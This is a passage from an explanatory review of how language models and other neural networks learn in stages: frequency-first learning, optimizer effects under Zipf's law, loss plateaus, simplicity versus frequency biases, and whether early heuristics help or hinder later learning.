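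A fit with thousands of adjustable numbers might succeed by chance, so untrained models are an important control. On Liu and colleagues' error scale, 0 is an exact fit and 1 is as bad as uniform guessing. Untrained Pythia models scored close to 1. The error fell by a factor of ten within a few hundred training steps, at nearly the same pace in models from 410 million to 6.9 billion weights. This is consistent with the early frequency stage in the models' outputs. The fit covered only the most frequent 70% of each vocabulary, so it does not show how well the direction captures the rest.

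### The same bias in people

Rubruck and colleagues also gave the label task to ten people. On each trial, participants saw one of eight planets and had to choose the three plants that belonged to it. Nobody told them that some plants belonged to several planets and others to only one. They trained for about an hour a day over three days, received full feedback after each attempt, and repeated each trial until they got it right.

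The measure was how often people correctly left out a plant that did not belong to a planet. For the most widely shared plants, this rate fell at first. People wrongly chose those plants too often, as they would if they had learned which answers were common before learning which plants belonged to which planet. Convolutional networks and linear networks with bias terms showed the same dip, but linear networks without bias terms did not. A second group of 46 people, recruited online, learned more slowly but showed the same pattern.

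The dip shows that people can learn how often each answer occurs before they learn the task, but it doesn't show that they learn by anything like gradient descent. Someone who has to press three buttons without knowing the answer may deliberately choose common ones because that is a sensible way to guess. Rubruck and colleagues compare the shapes of the curves, not their size, and acknowledge that the data cannot distinguish a built-in bias from overlap between the planets. The result also doesn't extend to how children learn words, which frequency hardly predicted in Chang and Bergen's comparison.

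### Zipf's law and the optimizer

Word frequencies in natural text are very uneven. Under Zipf's law, the k-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. If a vocabulary of 50,000 words followed this law exactly, the 100 most common words would make up about 46% of the text, and the rarest 25,000 would make up about 6%.

A word's frequency affects how quickly a model learns it. Kunstner and colleagues illustrate this with a problem in which each word has its own error. At each step, gradient descent multiplies a word's error by 1 − learning rate × frequency. Raising the learning rate shrinks every error faster, but above 1/(frequency of the most common word), that word's error overshoots zero. At exactly this rate, gradient descent fits the most common word in one step, but under Zipf's law it takes about 693 steps to halve the error of the thousandth most common word.

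The same happened in a small GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text. Kunstner and colleagues sorted the tokens by frequency into groups that each made up about 10% of the text. Stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small batch of text at each step, made little or no progress on the rarest groups. When the team added about 10,000 rare classes to a task of recognizing digits in pictures, gradient descent stalled on the rare half of the data, which suggests that the cause is the imbalance and not something peculiar to language. Gradient descent also stalled when it used all the data at every step, so small batches missing rare words is not the only cause.

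Kunstner and colleagues also note that, in a model with a bias term, the loss on rare words rises at first, as it did for "lollipop" in Chang and Bergen's LSTM. This happens because training lowers a rare word's shared score everywhere, including in the few places where the word belongs.

Developers train most language models with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so a weight with tiny gradients can move about as fast as one with large gradients. Sign descent, a simpler method, has a similar effect because it uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. In the small GPT-2, Adam made progress on all the frequency groups.

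Kunstner and Bach calculated how quickly a linear model learns to predict each word from the previous one when it is trained on squared error and word frequencies follow Zipf's law. By their formulas for very large vocabularies, gradient descent on a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would remove half of the avoidable error in about 90 steps but need about 5,700 to remove 90%. The quick early gains come from common words, and most of the steps after that go to learning rare ones. Sign descent, with a well-chosen step size, would remove 90% in about 200 steps. Their measurements on OpenWebText roughly follow these formulas.

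Pythia and many other models trained with Adam go through a frequency stage, which is hard to explain if the shared score leads because its gradient is larger. Adam evens out gradient sizes, so it should remove that lead. Sign descent, which also evens them out, does remove it in the eight-word text. In one step on the whole text, the shared score for "the" rises by one unit, but the context score for "the" after "the" falls by one unit, and the context scores for the nouns after "the" rise by one. The nouns are ahead after the first step instead of the twelfth.

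Word frequency probably comes first because Adam evens out the size of the updates but not how often each pattern appears in the data. A batch of ordinary text contains "the" many times but lacks most of the contexts the model must eventually distinguish. Nearly every batch therefore pushes the model toward the same word frequencies, while a rare context affects the updates only when it appears. A deep network also has to build an internal representation of a context before it can use it, whereas a direction common to all inputs is available almost from the start. Both reasons fit the evidence, but the experiments on Adam measured the loss on common and rare words, not the frequency stage itself, so they do not show how much each reason contributes.

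Adam also changes where the frequency stage would end. Kar finds that in a model with only shared scores, Adam leaves rare tokens below their true frequencies, which plain gradient descent would reach. When a rare token appears, its gradient is suddenly large, so Adam divides the upward update by a large number. That number shrinks during the long gap before the token appears again, so the small downward updates become relatively larger. The size of the shortfall depends on the ratio of the average gap to the length of Adam's running average. For a simplified version of Adam and a token that appears at regular intervals, the final probability is 77% of the true frequency when the gap equals that length and 22% when the gap is five times as long. With random intervals and long gaps, the shortfall was even larger.

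Kar's experiments are small enough to run on an ordinary processor, and the effect depends heavily on batch size. With a batch of 4,096 tokens and a common Adam setting, the gap between a token's appearances is longer than the span of Adam's running average for every token rarer than about one in 80,000. Large training runs use batches of millions of tokens. At 2 million, the same formula puts the threshold at one in 40 million, so only the very rarest tokens would be affected. The choice of optimizer can also matter. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that Muon, a newer optimizer, learns rare classes more evenly than Adam.

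### What would remove the frequency stage?

If the explanation is right, a model should skip the word-frequency stage when learning word frequencies wouldn't improve its predictions. In the text "A B C D A B C D …", with a four-word vocabulary, every word has a frequency of 1/4, which is also what an untrained model predicts, so the shared gradients are all zero. The context score for B after A has a gradient of −3/16, so the predictor starts learning word pairs at the first step. Researchers could test the explanation on real text by recoding it so that all its tokens were about equally common, then training a language model on it. If the outputs still resembled the original word frequencies early in training, something other than the shared gradient would have to be responsible.

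A model with no bias term should also stop learning frequency first if its inputs have nothing in common. Rubruck and colleagues confirm this for images with their separated digits. In the eight-word text, removing the shared scores has the same effect because the model then learns each context's continuations independently, and the probability of "the the" never overtakes that of the nouns. Kunstner and colleagues similarly report that gradient descent fits rare classes as fast as common ones when the examples barely overlap. This condition is unrealistic for language because contexts share most of their words.

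A third way is to start the output bias terms at the logarithms of the word frequencies. If the rest of the network contributes almost nothing at that point, the shared gradients are zero before training begins. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) proposes this for translation models to bypass the early stage.

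## Why does learning go on in stages, and what sets their order?

Learning goes on in stages because a network often has to change several of its parts before an extra word of context helps, and until then gradient descent has almost no slope to follow. The loss hardly falls for a while, then drops quickly. This explains the pauses but not the order. Researchers have proposed that networks learn simple statistics first, that they adopt a rule once there is enough data to justify its complexity, or that they learn whatever is most common. For sequences of words, these proposals predict nearly the same order, so researchers need artificial data to tell them apart.

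### Plateaus in an artificial language

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, studied plateaus, the stretches of training in which the loss hardly falls. In their main example, the next token depends on the previous three, and every training text comes from a different, randomly generated language. Memorising one table of counts therefore doesn't help, and the model has to learn a method for counting within each text. Edelman and colleagues had used this task a year earlier to show that models learn it in phases.

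Like the n-gram predictors, such a method can use more or less context, but its counts come only from the text so far. The bigram method, for example, finds every earlier occurrence of the latest token and counts the tokens that followed it. The model's test loss fell in steps during training, with plateaus at the losses of the unigram, bigram, trigram and 4-gram methods.

### Why the slope disappears

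The explanation starts from a formula for the gradient on a single weight θ:

gradient on θ = average over texts of the sum over words of (p(model) − p(true)) × (change in log p(model) per unit of θ)

The first factor is the model's error on a word, and the second is how much the prediction changes when the weight changes. A weight gets a net push only if its effects on the predictions correlate with the errors. If the errors are large but unrelated to anything the weight can change, the pushes from different words cancel.

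Varre and colleagues' Proposition 3.2 describes a case in which the gradient is zero for every weight. Suppose that at some point in training the sensitivities depend only on the last few words (and, in their task, on which language produced the text). We can then replace the true probability given the whole text in the formula with the true probability given those few words. If the model already predicts that probability correctly, the error term is zero on average, and so is the gradient. The model could still do better by using more context, but no small change to any one weight would help.

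Suppose a predictor trained on the eight-word text "the A the B the C the D …" has learned only word pairs, so it gives each noun a probability of 1/4 after "the". Its error on B is 1/4 − 1 = −3/4 after "A the", where B always follows, and +1/4 after "B the", "C the" and "D the", where B never follows. These four contexts are equally common, so the errors cancel for any weight that affects B by the same amount in all four: −3/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.

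The plateau requires the condition on the sensitivities. A predictor with a separate adjustable score for B after "A the" would get a gradient of 1/8 × (−3/4) = −3/32 on that score and would start learning the longer context immediately, so a table of scores has no plateau here. A Transformer can have a plateau because it starts without a score for each longer context and has to build the equivalent from parts.

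### Two parts that are useless alone

The network in the proof is a simplified two-layer Transformer made only of attention heads, the parts that select which earlier tokens to use. In the first layer, one head copies the previous token, another copies the token before that, and so on. The second layer finds earlier places in the text where the copied tokens match the latest ones, and averages the tokens that followed. Switching off the heads that copy the more distant tokens turns the 4-gram method into the trigram or bigram method.

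When a head is off, the second layer has nothing to read from it, so the weights that would read it get no gradient. The head's own weights also get no gradient as long as nothing reads it. Suppose, for simplicity, that one weight u sets how strongly the first layer copies a token, another weight v sets how strongly the second layer reads the copy, and the model's use of the token is u × v. The gradient on u is then proportional to v, and the gradient on v is proportional to u. If both weights are exactly zero, they stay there. If both are 0.001, each increases the other by a fixed percentage per step, and their product doubles at regular intervals. The product takes about 20 doublings to grow from a millionth to 1. After the first ten it is still about a thousandth, so the loss has barely moved, and nearly all of the improvement comes in the last few. The S-shaped learning curve of deep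 linear networks has the same cause.

Real training runs leave a plateau in roughly this way. The loss surface there is almost flat but curves downward in some direction, and a small displacement along that direction grows. Varre and colleagues attribute the escape to this curvature or to noise from training on small batches, but they leave analyzing it to later work.

Varre and colleagues' theorem also holds exactly only in a limit. The gradient at each counting method goes to zero as the texts grow infinitely long, so that counts match the true probabilities, and as the weights grow infinitely large, so that attention ignores every position that doesn't match. They therefore call these points *near*-stationary. The requirement on the weights is mild, because the part of the gradient that depends on it shrinks exponentially. The requirement on length is harder to remove, and they note that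 it is unclear which method a Transformer learns from short texts, even at the end of training.

Ordinary language models differ more from the artificial setup, because their average loss falls smoothly and they store much of what they learn in their weights instead of counting it afresh in each text. But Proposition 3.2 applies to any next-token predictor trained on cross-entropy that meets its conditions, and it could explain the sudden drops that Chang and colleagues saw in the loss on single tokens.

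### Why the previous token first?

In a second experiment, Varre and colleagues examined the network's internals during training. Each language had five tokens, each text was 32 tokens long, and the next token depended on the previous two. At first, both heads in the first layer spread their attention evenly over all earlier tokens. Then both focused on the previous token, and the network behaved like the bigram method. Much later, the second head shifted to the token before that, and the loss dropped to its final level.

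The theory predicts a pause at the bigram method, but also at a method that matches only the token two places back. Varre and colleagues say that neither token is more important than the other in these random languages, and the theorem does not determine which pause a network reaches first.

The statistics of English are a better reason for a learner to start with nearby words. In Jurafsky and Martin's newspaper text, the first word of context improved prediction far more than the second. Because this reason depends on the text rather than on where gradients vanish, a theory of the learning order has to specify whether what matters is how simple a pattern is, how much it improves prediction, or how often it occurs.

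### Simple statistics first

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, conjecture that a network learning to classify uses the simpler, low-order statistics of its data first and higher-order ones later. This is now known as the distributional simplicity bias. In a set of images, a first-order statistic is the average value of each pixel. A second-order statistic, the covariance, describes how pairs of pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels at once.

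They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as birds, cats and trucks. They made three artificial copies, each more realistic than the last, and trained four convolutional networks from the same starting weights, one on the real photographs and one on each copy. They then tested all four on real photographs.

| Training images | What they share with the real photographs | Steps for which test accuracy matches training on real photographs |
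|---|---|---|
| Random draws with the right averages and covariances | First- and second-order statistics of each class | About 50 |
| Images from a generative network (WGAN) | The same, and some higher-order statistics | About 1,000 |
| Images from a diffusion model (cifar5m) | More of the higher-order statistics | About 2,000 |

The random draws look like blurred patches of colour, yet for 50 steps, training on them gave the same accuracy as training on real photographs. The team found the same pattern in several other kinds of network, including a Transformer for images. It also appeared in a network already trained on a larger photograph collection, so the order does not depend on starting from random weights.

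Refinetti and colleagues derived the order in the simplest case. They trained a single artificial neuron to separate two classes of points whose first two coordinates fill two rectangles. The neuron's weights first pointed along the difference between the class averages, then rotated toward Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method that corrects this difference for the spread within each class. Finally, a fourth-order statistic moved the weights toward the perfect boundary, which can't be located from the averages and spread alone.

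The boundary was a straight line throughout, so the neuron learned the same kind of function at each stage, but from more complicated properties of the data. In an older proposal, the function itself becomes more complex. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reports that networks start with an essentially linear classifier and then learn more complex functions, but leaves open which measure of complexity is the right one.

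The evidence that networks learn averages and covariances first is stronger than the evidence that they then learn higher-order statistics in a strict sequence. No distribution has adjustable third-order statistics but no higher-order ones, so Refinetti and colleagues had to use generative networks, which reproduce many orders at once and none exactly. They also found that training on the two more realistic copies matched training on real photographs for longer than it would have if the network used every third-order statistic as soon as it used any. They infer that only part of the higher-order information matters at that stage.

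### Grafting and deleting statistics

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed this design in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. They trained networks on real data and tested them on artificial data, which shows more directly what an ordinary network relies on. If a network uses only averages and covariances, then giving an image of an aeroplane the averages and covariances of bird images should make the network label it a bird, and deleting all higher-order information should not hurt its performance.

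The first test used images edited by the smallest change that would give one class the statistics of another. Edited aeroplanes still looked much like aeroplanes to a person. When the edit matched both averages and covariances, one family of networks classified the images as the new class more than 40% of the time after 1,024 training steps. Guessing would give 10%, and a network that ignored the edit would choose the new class far less often than that.

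For the second test, they generated images that had the right low-order statistics but were otherwise as random as possible. Accuracy peaked early and low on images with only first-order information, and later and higher on images with second-order information. On some datasets, networks early in training classified images with independently drawn pixels more accurately than they classified real photographs.

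In both tests the effect then faded, and accuracy often fell below chance. The loss on the artificial images therefore fell while the network learned the simple statistics, then rose as it began to depend on other statistics. The loss rose little on handwritten digits, probably because averages and covariances are enough to produce recognisable digits.

Belrose and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for the order of the stages, which they present as a motivation rather than a proof. They write a network's average loss as a sum of terms, one set for each order of statistic, and the terms of order n are divided by n factorial (1, 2, 6, 24 and so on). At the start of training, the higher terms should therefore contribute very little, so gradient descent should be able to reduce the loss most through the lower ones. This assumes that the loss is smooth enough to be written as such a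 sum and that nothing in an untrained network inflates the higher terms.

### The same test on text

In text, these statistics correspond to n-grams. Belrose and colleagues prove that if each token is coded as a list of zeros with a single one marking which token it is, the statistics of order n are exactly the frequencies of combinations of n tokens, including combinations with gaps between the tokens. Word frequencies are therefore first-order statistics, and the frequencies of word pairs are second-order.

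Researchers generated text from the unigram and bigram frequencies of the Pythia models' training data and measured the models' loss on it at many checkpoints. The loss fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, first on the unigram text and then on the bigram text, and then rose until about step 1,024. Once a model starts to use grammar and longer phrases, it does worse on words drawn at random because it gives high probability to continuations that would make sense.

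After step 1,024 the loss on the artificial text fell again, which had not happened with images. Belrose and colleagues think the models had learned to recognise from the earlier part of a sequence that the words were random, and to adjust their predictions. In the largest Pythia model, they found that the loss was the same at every position in a sequence at early checkpoints, but fell as the sequence went on at later ones. They checked only six points in training, so the timing is approximate. In smaller models the loss seemed to rise again late in training.

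Belrose and colleagues speculate that the loss rises in the middle stretch because the models partly forget the early statistics, and that large models have room to retain more of them. The loss could also rise because a model keeps the word frequencies but gives them less weight whenever the context suggests something else. Liu and colleagues found a word-frequency direction in the output weights of finished models, which favours the second explanation, at least for unigrams.

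The loss did not rise on text generated from 3-gram and 4-gram frequencies. On 3-gram text, it levelled off at the point where the loss on single-word and word-pair text rose. The U-shaped curve is therefore evidence that models pass through a stage of relying on single words and pairs, but not that they pass through such a stage for every length of n-gram.

### When a rule pays for itself

A different account starts from data compression. A person who wants to send someone a long text in as few bits as possible can first send a set of rules for predicting it, then send only the corrections. More rules make the first message longer and the second shorter. The total is

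total bits = bits to state the rules + sum of the loss, in bits, over all words

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) proposes that neural networks choose among features of the data as if they were minimising the total number of bits needed to state a rule and to encode the data with it. Stating a rule takes a fixed number of bits, but the number it saves grows with the amount of data, so with enough data every useful rule saves more bits than it takes to state.

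Suppose two rules have savings that add together. The simple one takes 100 bits to state and saves 0.01 bits per word. The complex one takes 10,000 bits to state and saves 0.5 bits per word. Their net savings are as follows.

| Words of data | Net saving of the simple rule | Net saving of the complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −50 bits | −7,500 bits |
| 10,000 | 0 | −5,000 bits |
| 20,000 | 100 bits | 0 |
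| 100,000 | 900 bits | 40,000 bits |

The simple rule breaks even after 10,000 words and the complex one after 20,000. A learner that minimised the total would therefore adopt the simple rule first, even though the complex one saves 50 times as much per word. It would keep the simple rule after adopting the complex one, because the two rules' savings add together. If the complex rule instead made the simple one redundant, the learner would drop the simple rule at about 20,200 words, when the complex rule's net saving overtakes the simple rule's.

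Marty and colleagues tested the second situation, in which features compete. Their networks classified handwritten digits as small or large. Each image contained three clues: the digit's shape, its colour (which indicated the correct answer in most of the data), and a small watermark from a bank of random patterns. They shuffled one clue at a time across the test images and measured the loss in accuracy to see which clue a network relied on.

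Networks trained on few images relied on colour, and networks trained on more relied on shape. In a second set-up, where the watermark was the most reliable clue but networks had to memorise many patterns to use it, they relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the watermark with more. Making the colour less reliable caused networks to switch to shape with less data, and adding patterns to memorise meant they needed more data to switch to the watermark. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts an abrupt switch because each candidate rule uses only one clue, but real networks switched gradually and mixed clues during the change.

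The high correlation depends on how Marty and colleagues measured the complexity of a rule. No one can read off the number of bits it takes to state a rule in a network's weights, so they trained networks on data in which only one clue was informative and added up the extra loss on new examples until learning was complete. By this measure, a simple rule is one that a network learns from few examples. The prediction is still informative, because they measured each clue separately and then predicted what would happen when the clues competed. But it cannot explain why colour takes fewer examples to learn than shape.

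### Training time and amount of data

Marty and colleagues found their order by varying the amount of data, training a separate network from scratch on each dataset size. The Pythia curves and the comparisons of photographs with their artificial copies show an order in training time within one run. The two are easy to confuse in language model pretraining, where data and training time grow together because the model mostly sees new text at every step.

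Gradient descent can take longer to learn a rule than it takes for the data to make that rule worth having. After 3.3 million tokens, Chang and colleagues' GPT-2 models still wrote little but "the" and punctuation at low temperature, although a program that counted word pairs would have had a useful table of the common ones by then. The compression account therefore gives at best the earliest point at which a rule is worth having. The plateaus in Varre and colleagues' experiments are further delays of this kind, since a better method is available but the network takes thousands of steps to find it.

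Training for many passes over a small, fixed text would distinguish an order set by the amount of data from one set by training time. If data sets the limit, a network should never adopt a rule that the text is too short to justify, however long it trains, though it might memorise the text instead. If time sets the limit, the network should eventually adopt the rule. Refinetti and colleagues found both orders in a single neuron. It used averages before higher-order statistics during training. Neurons trained on small samples also did no better than neurons trained on random draws with the same averages and covariances. A single neuron is much simpler than a language model, but the result suggests that the two orders can agree without being the same.

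### Simple patterns or common patterns?

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether networks prefer simple patterns at all. Networks might instead learn whatever occurs most often in the training data, and simple patterns might be common because of nature or the way people collect data. The paper raises this possibility while asking whether the distributional simplicity bias shares a cause with spectral bias, the tendency of networks to fit slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. Neither bias follows from the other, because the first concerns the statistics of the data and the second concerns the shape of the function the network learns, but a bias toward common patterns could produce both.

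In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, the philosophers of science Batterman and Woodward (2025) argue that a complete explanation of what networks learn must include the structure of the world that the data comes from. In photographs, brightness usually changes slowly within an object and abruptly at its edge. Slow variation therefore accounts for much more of the contrast in an image than fine detail does, at every scale. Batterman and Woodward are explaining why networks do well on new images, not the order in which networks learn. But a learner that picked up the largest regularities in such images first would learn smooth patches before fine texture.

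For runs of words, frequency and simplicity can't be separated. A longer run can't occur more often than any shorter run inside it, and it also takes more words to state. For example, "of the" can't occur more often than "the". Both explanations therefore predict the order that Michaelov and colleagues found.

The compression account contains both quantities. A rule's saving per word is its saving each time it applies, multiplied by the share of words to which it applies, so the amount of text it needs is

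words needed = bits to state the rule / (share of words where it applies × bits saved each time)

Halving the number of bits needed to state a rule has the same effect as doubling the rule's frequency. A rule that takes 1,000 bits to state and saves 1 bit at every tenth word needs 10,000 words to save as many bits as it takes to state. A rule that takes only 100 bits but saves 1 bit at every thousandth word needs 100,000. If the account is right, a network should learn a complex rule before a simple one when the complex rule is common enough.

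Marty and colleagues' experiments do not quite settle whether simplicity or frequency sets the order. Enlarging the bank of watermarks made that clue more complex and delayed learning, as the simplicity account predicts. But it also meant that each pattern appeared in fewer images, which would have slowed a learner sensitive only to frequency too. The switch from colour to shape is better evidence for simplicity, since every image had both a colour and a shape. However, the same colour recurs across images while no two people write a 7 in the same way, so whether colour was also more frequent than shape depends on what counts as the same pattern.

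*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (Bardone, Merger and Goldt, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that simplicity sets the order. Diffusion models generate images by learning to remove noise. For about the first 1,000 training steps, a model trained on CIFAR-10 removed noise from real photographs no better than from random images with the same averages and covariances. To find out why, Bardone and colleagues built artificial data with two hidden directions. The data varies more along the first than along other directions, a difference in a pairwise statistic, while along the second it differs from pure noise only in a fourth-order statistic. Every example contains both patterns, so neither is more common.

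A very simple network provably needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of dimensions to learn the pairwise pattern, and at least the cube of that number to learn the fourth-order one. As with the product of two small weights, a small starting value makes the early push weak. With 10,000 dimensions, a random starting direction overlaps with a hidden one by about 0.01. The push toward the pairwise pattern is proportional to that overlap, while the push toward the fourth-order pattern is proportional to its cube, about a millionth.

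This is a preference for low-order statistics even when both patterns are equally frequent. But if the hidden quantities behind the two patterns are correlated, the fourth-order pattern can also be learned from a number of examples proportional to the number of dimensions. A simple pattern can therefore make a complex one easier to find. The proof covers only a network with a single list of weights and does not deal with text.

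A test on text would need two rules that differ in complexity but save the same number of bits per use, with frequencies the experimenter can set. In the first rule, the marker P is always followed by Y and the marker Q always by Z. In the second, the marker R is followed by Y if the two tokens before it are the same and by Z if they differ. If Y and Z are equally common, and each of those two tokens is equally likely to be either of two symbols, both rules save 1 bit per use. Neither token before R helps with the prediction by itself, so a model can't learn half of the second rule. The experimenter could then gradually make R more common relative to P and Q combined. If only frequency matters, models should learn the second rule first as soon as R is more common. If only simplicity matters, they should learn the first rule first at any ratio. On the compression account, the order should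 reverse when the ratio of R's frequency to that of P and Q combined equals the ratio of the second rule's complexity to the first's. The experimenter could measure each rule's complexity beforehand by training a model on that rule alone.

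## Do early heuristics help or hinder later learning?

Early heuristics can help or hinder later learning, depending on whether they direct a network toward what it has to learn next. A rule that always comes first may be a necessary step, a useful but dispensable one, or an obstacle, so the order of learning alone can't show whether the rule helps. If the heuristic is necessary, a network that cannot learn it will never gain the later ability. If it is merely useful, the network will gain the ability more slowly or less fully without it, and if it is an obstacle, the network will do better without it. Researchers have tested these claims by changing early training and measuring the effect on later learning.

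### Is an early heuristic ever necessary?

In *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, Clara Meister and colleagues tried to let translation models skip the word-frequency stage by giving them the frequencies at the start. A word's logit is the sum of a score that depends on the context and a bias that doesn't, so softmax makes its probability a product:

p(word in this context) ∝ exp(contextual score) × exp(bias)

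If each bias starts at the logarithm of the word's frequency, the second factor is the frequency itself. The first factor then only has to represent how much more or less likely than usual the context makes a word. In the eight-word text "the A the B the C the D …", the correct factors after "the" are 0 for "the" and 2 for each noun, which raises the noun's probability from 1/8 to 1/4. Because the factors are multiplied, the context can rule out even a very common word. Averaging the frequencies equally with the correct predictions would still give "the" a probability of 25% after another "the".

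Meister and colleagues compared this start with a bias of zero and with no bias term. They used six translation datasets, which pair English with German, Rundi and Afrikaans in both directions, and trained with five random seeds for each combination. They scored the translations by BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The models that started from word frequencies ended with comparable or better scores on five of the six datasets. They also scored higher over the first 20,000 updates on five of the six.

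An ordinary output bias does not take on this role by itself. When it started at zero, it hardly moved during training, so those models must have stored word frequencies elsewhere, perhaps in a direction of the output weights like the one Liu and colleagues found in language models. The team also removed the bias from trained German-to-English models. The model whose bias had started at zero still gave frequent words higher probabilities on average than rare words when they were the correct answer. This trend appeared to reverse in the model whose bias had started from word frequencies. The formula predicts a reversal, because the model never has to multiply the frequency of a word that makes up 6% of the text by more than 17, while it may have to multiply a rare word's frequency by thousands.

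These results show that a translation model does not have to learn word frequencies through training, but not that it could do without them, since the new starting point supplied them. A further experiment came closer to testing that. Earlier researchers had suspected that learning surface statistics harms a model's ability to generalise, so the team penalised models early in training for matching the word frequencies, then removed the penalty. The resulting models were no better than ordinary ones, and some were worse, including on text from other sources.

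This is some evidence that the frequency stage is useful, but the penalty also gave the models a false target. If the penalty had half the weight of the ordinary loss, for example, training would push a word's probability toward zero wherever the context made it less than half as likely as usual. The damage may have come from learning these wrong probabilities rather than from missing the frequency stage.

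There is stronger evidence that a pattern that appears later is a necessary step. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, which predicts hidden words. During training, some of BERT's attention heads come to link grammatically related words. One may link adjectives to the nouns they describe, and another may link verbs to their objects. This syntactic attention appeared abruptly at the start of a steep fall in the loss, between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The models' scores on BLIMP, the test of grammatical sentence pairs, jumped soon afterwards.

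To find out whether the grammar depended on the attention, the team changed what training rewarded:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention between grammatically linked words

A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table shows averages over three runs after 100,000 and 300,000 steps. The team tested the models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, after giving them some extra training.

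| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | BLIMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77, then 1.55 | 74%, then 75% | 74%, then 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02, then 1.76 | 67%, then 62% | 69%, then 73% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39, then 2.17 | 74%, then 77% | 59%, then 63% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75, then 1.55 | 75%, then 76% | 74%, then 75% |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training lowered the grammar scores, which did not recover with longer training. GLUE scores had nearly caught up by step 300,000. Syntactic attention therefore seems necessary for part of grammar but not for most of what GLUE measures. The suppressed models still did better than guessing, so they had learned some grammar by other means. The size of the final gap is uncertain because there were only three runs and each score had a standard error of about 5 points.

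Across 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the strength of the syntactic attention pattern and either grammar or loss. They suggest that a model needs only enough of the pattern to pass some threshold. Comparing finished models would not have revealed that grammar depends on the pattern, which is a good reason to intervene during training.

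### From word pairs to grammar

A heuristic can also help a learner find the relevant part of a sentence. English verbs agree with their subjects, but in most sentences the subject is the nearest noun before the verb, so "agree with the nearest noun" works almost as well. The two rules differ in sentences like "the dogs in the park bark". Hobbs and McCoy (2026), in *Collocational bootstrapping*, propose that learners can find the correct rule through word pairs. "Dog" occurs with "barks" far more often than "couch" does, so in "the dog on the couch barks" a learner can guess from the pairing which noun belongs to the verb. After many such cases, the learner could work out which position in the sentence determines the verb's form, whatever the words.

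They tested this with small Transformers and an artificial language of 40 nouns and 40 verbs, each with a singular and a plural form. In every training sentence, the nouns were either all singular or all plural, so no sentence showed which noun the verb agreed with. They varied only how predictable the subject-verb pairings were. Each verb had 30 possible subjects, and the probability of its r-th most common subject was proportional to 1/r^α. At α = 0, each subject has a probability of about 3%. The most common subject has a probability of about 41% at α = 1.4 and about 83% at α = 3.

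In the hardest test, each sentence paired a verb with a subject that the model had never seen with it and added other nouns of the opposite number, as in "By the climbers the driver by the writers hunts". The models were almost perfect at about α = 1.4 and did poorly at both extremes, for different reasons. In separate tests, models trained on pairings that were too varied handled new subjects but not misleading nouns, because nothing indicated which noun the verb agreed with. Models trained on pairings that were too predictable ignored misleading nouns but failed on new subjects, apparently because they had memorised particular pairs. The heuristic therefore helped learning at moderate strength but hindered it when it was strong enough to make a general rule unnecessary.

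Real speech seems to fall near the useful range. Hobbs and McCoy extracted 2.8 million subject-verb pairs from transcripts of adults talking to children and fitted the same formula to the 100 most frequent verbs, which gave a best value of 1.43 for α. They warn against reading much into the close match, since the artificial language was so unlike real speech, and both children and networks trained on such speech still make agreement errors with misleading nouns.

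The experiment shows that word pairs can be enough to single out the right rule. It doesn't show that learners need them, because ordinary text contains some sentences like "the dogs in the park bark", which a learner could use directly. The experiment changed the text instead of the early stage of training, and measured the models only after training. It is therefore an inference that the successful models first relied on word pairs and then moved on to the general rule. Testing copies of the models saved during training could confirm this.

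### When a simple rule gets in the way

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) make the clearest claim that an early heuristic delays a better one. They trained two-layer Transformers on the counting task that Varre and colleagues later used. The texts came from Markov chains, in which the next symbol's probabilities depend only on the current symbol. The loss quickly fell to the unigram method's level, stayed near it for a long time, and then dropped to the bigram method's level.

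To test whether learning the unigram method first helps, the team varied how useful symbol frequencies were for prediction. Suppose a text has two symbols, A and B. If A follows either symbol 90% of the time, knowing the current symbol adds nothing to knowing the frequencies. If each symbol is instead followed by itself 90% of the time, A and B are equally common in the long run, so their frequencies don't help, but the current symbol still predicts the next with 90% accuracy. Models trained on texts of the second kind learned the bigram method much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original mixture of texts. The unigram stage is therefore not necessary for learning the bigram method.

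It is less certain that the unigram stage caused the delay, and Edelman and colleagues say only that it "may delay" the bigram solution. Removing the information in the frequencies also made the current symbol more useful for prediction. In long texts from two-symbol chains with random probabilities, knowing the current symbol lowers the loss by about 0.12 bits per prediction beyond what the frequencies achieve. When the chains are symmetric, so the two symbols are equally common, it lowers the loss by about 0.28 bits. The models may have learned faster because the bigram method's advantage was more than twice as large, rather than because the unigram heuristic no longer helped.

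The team's mathematics supports the distraction account, but only for a simplified model. The bigram method requires the first layer to attend to the previous symbol. In ordinary chains, the first training step instead pushes that layer mainly toward the current position, and with an untrained second layer this amounts to counting frequencies. In symmetric chains this strong push disappears. However, the simplified model spent little or no time in the unigram stage when the team trained it, so the calculation may not explain the long plateau in real Transformers. A cleaner test would leave the texts unchanged and give the model running counts of each symbol, much as Meister and colleagues supplied word frequencies. If learning the unigram method causes the delay, this should shorten the plateau.

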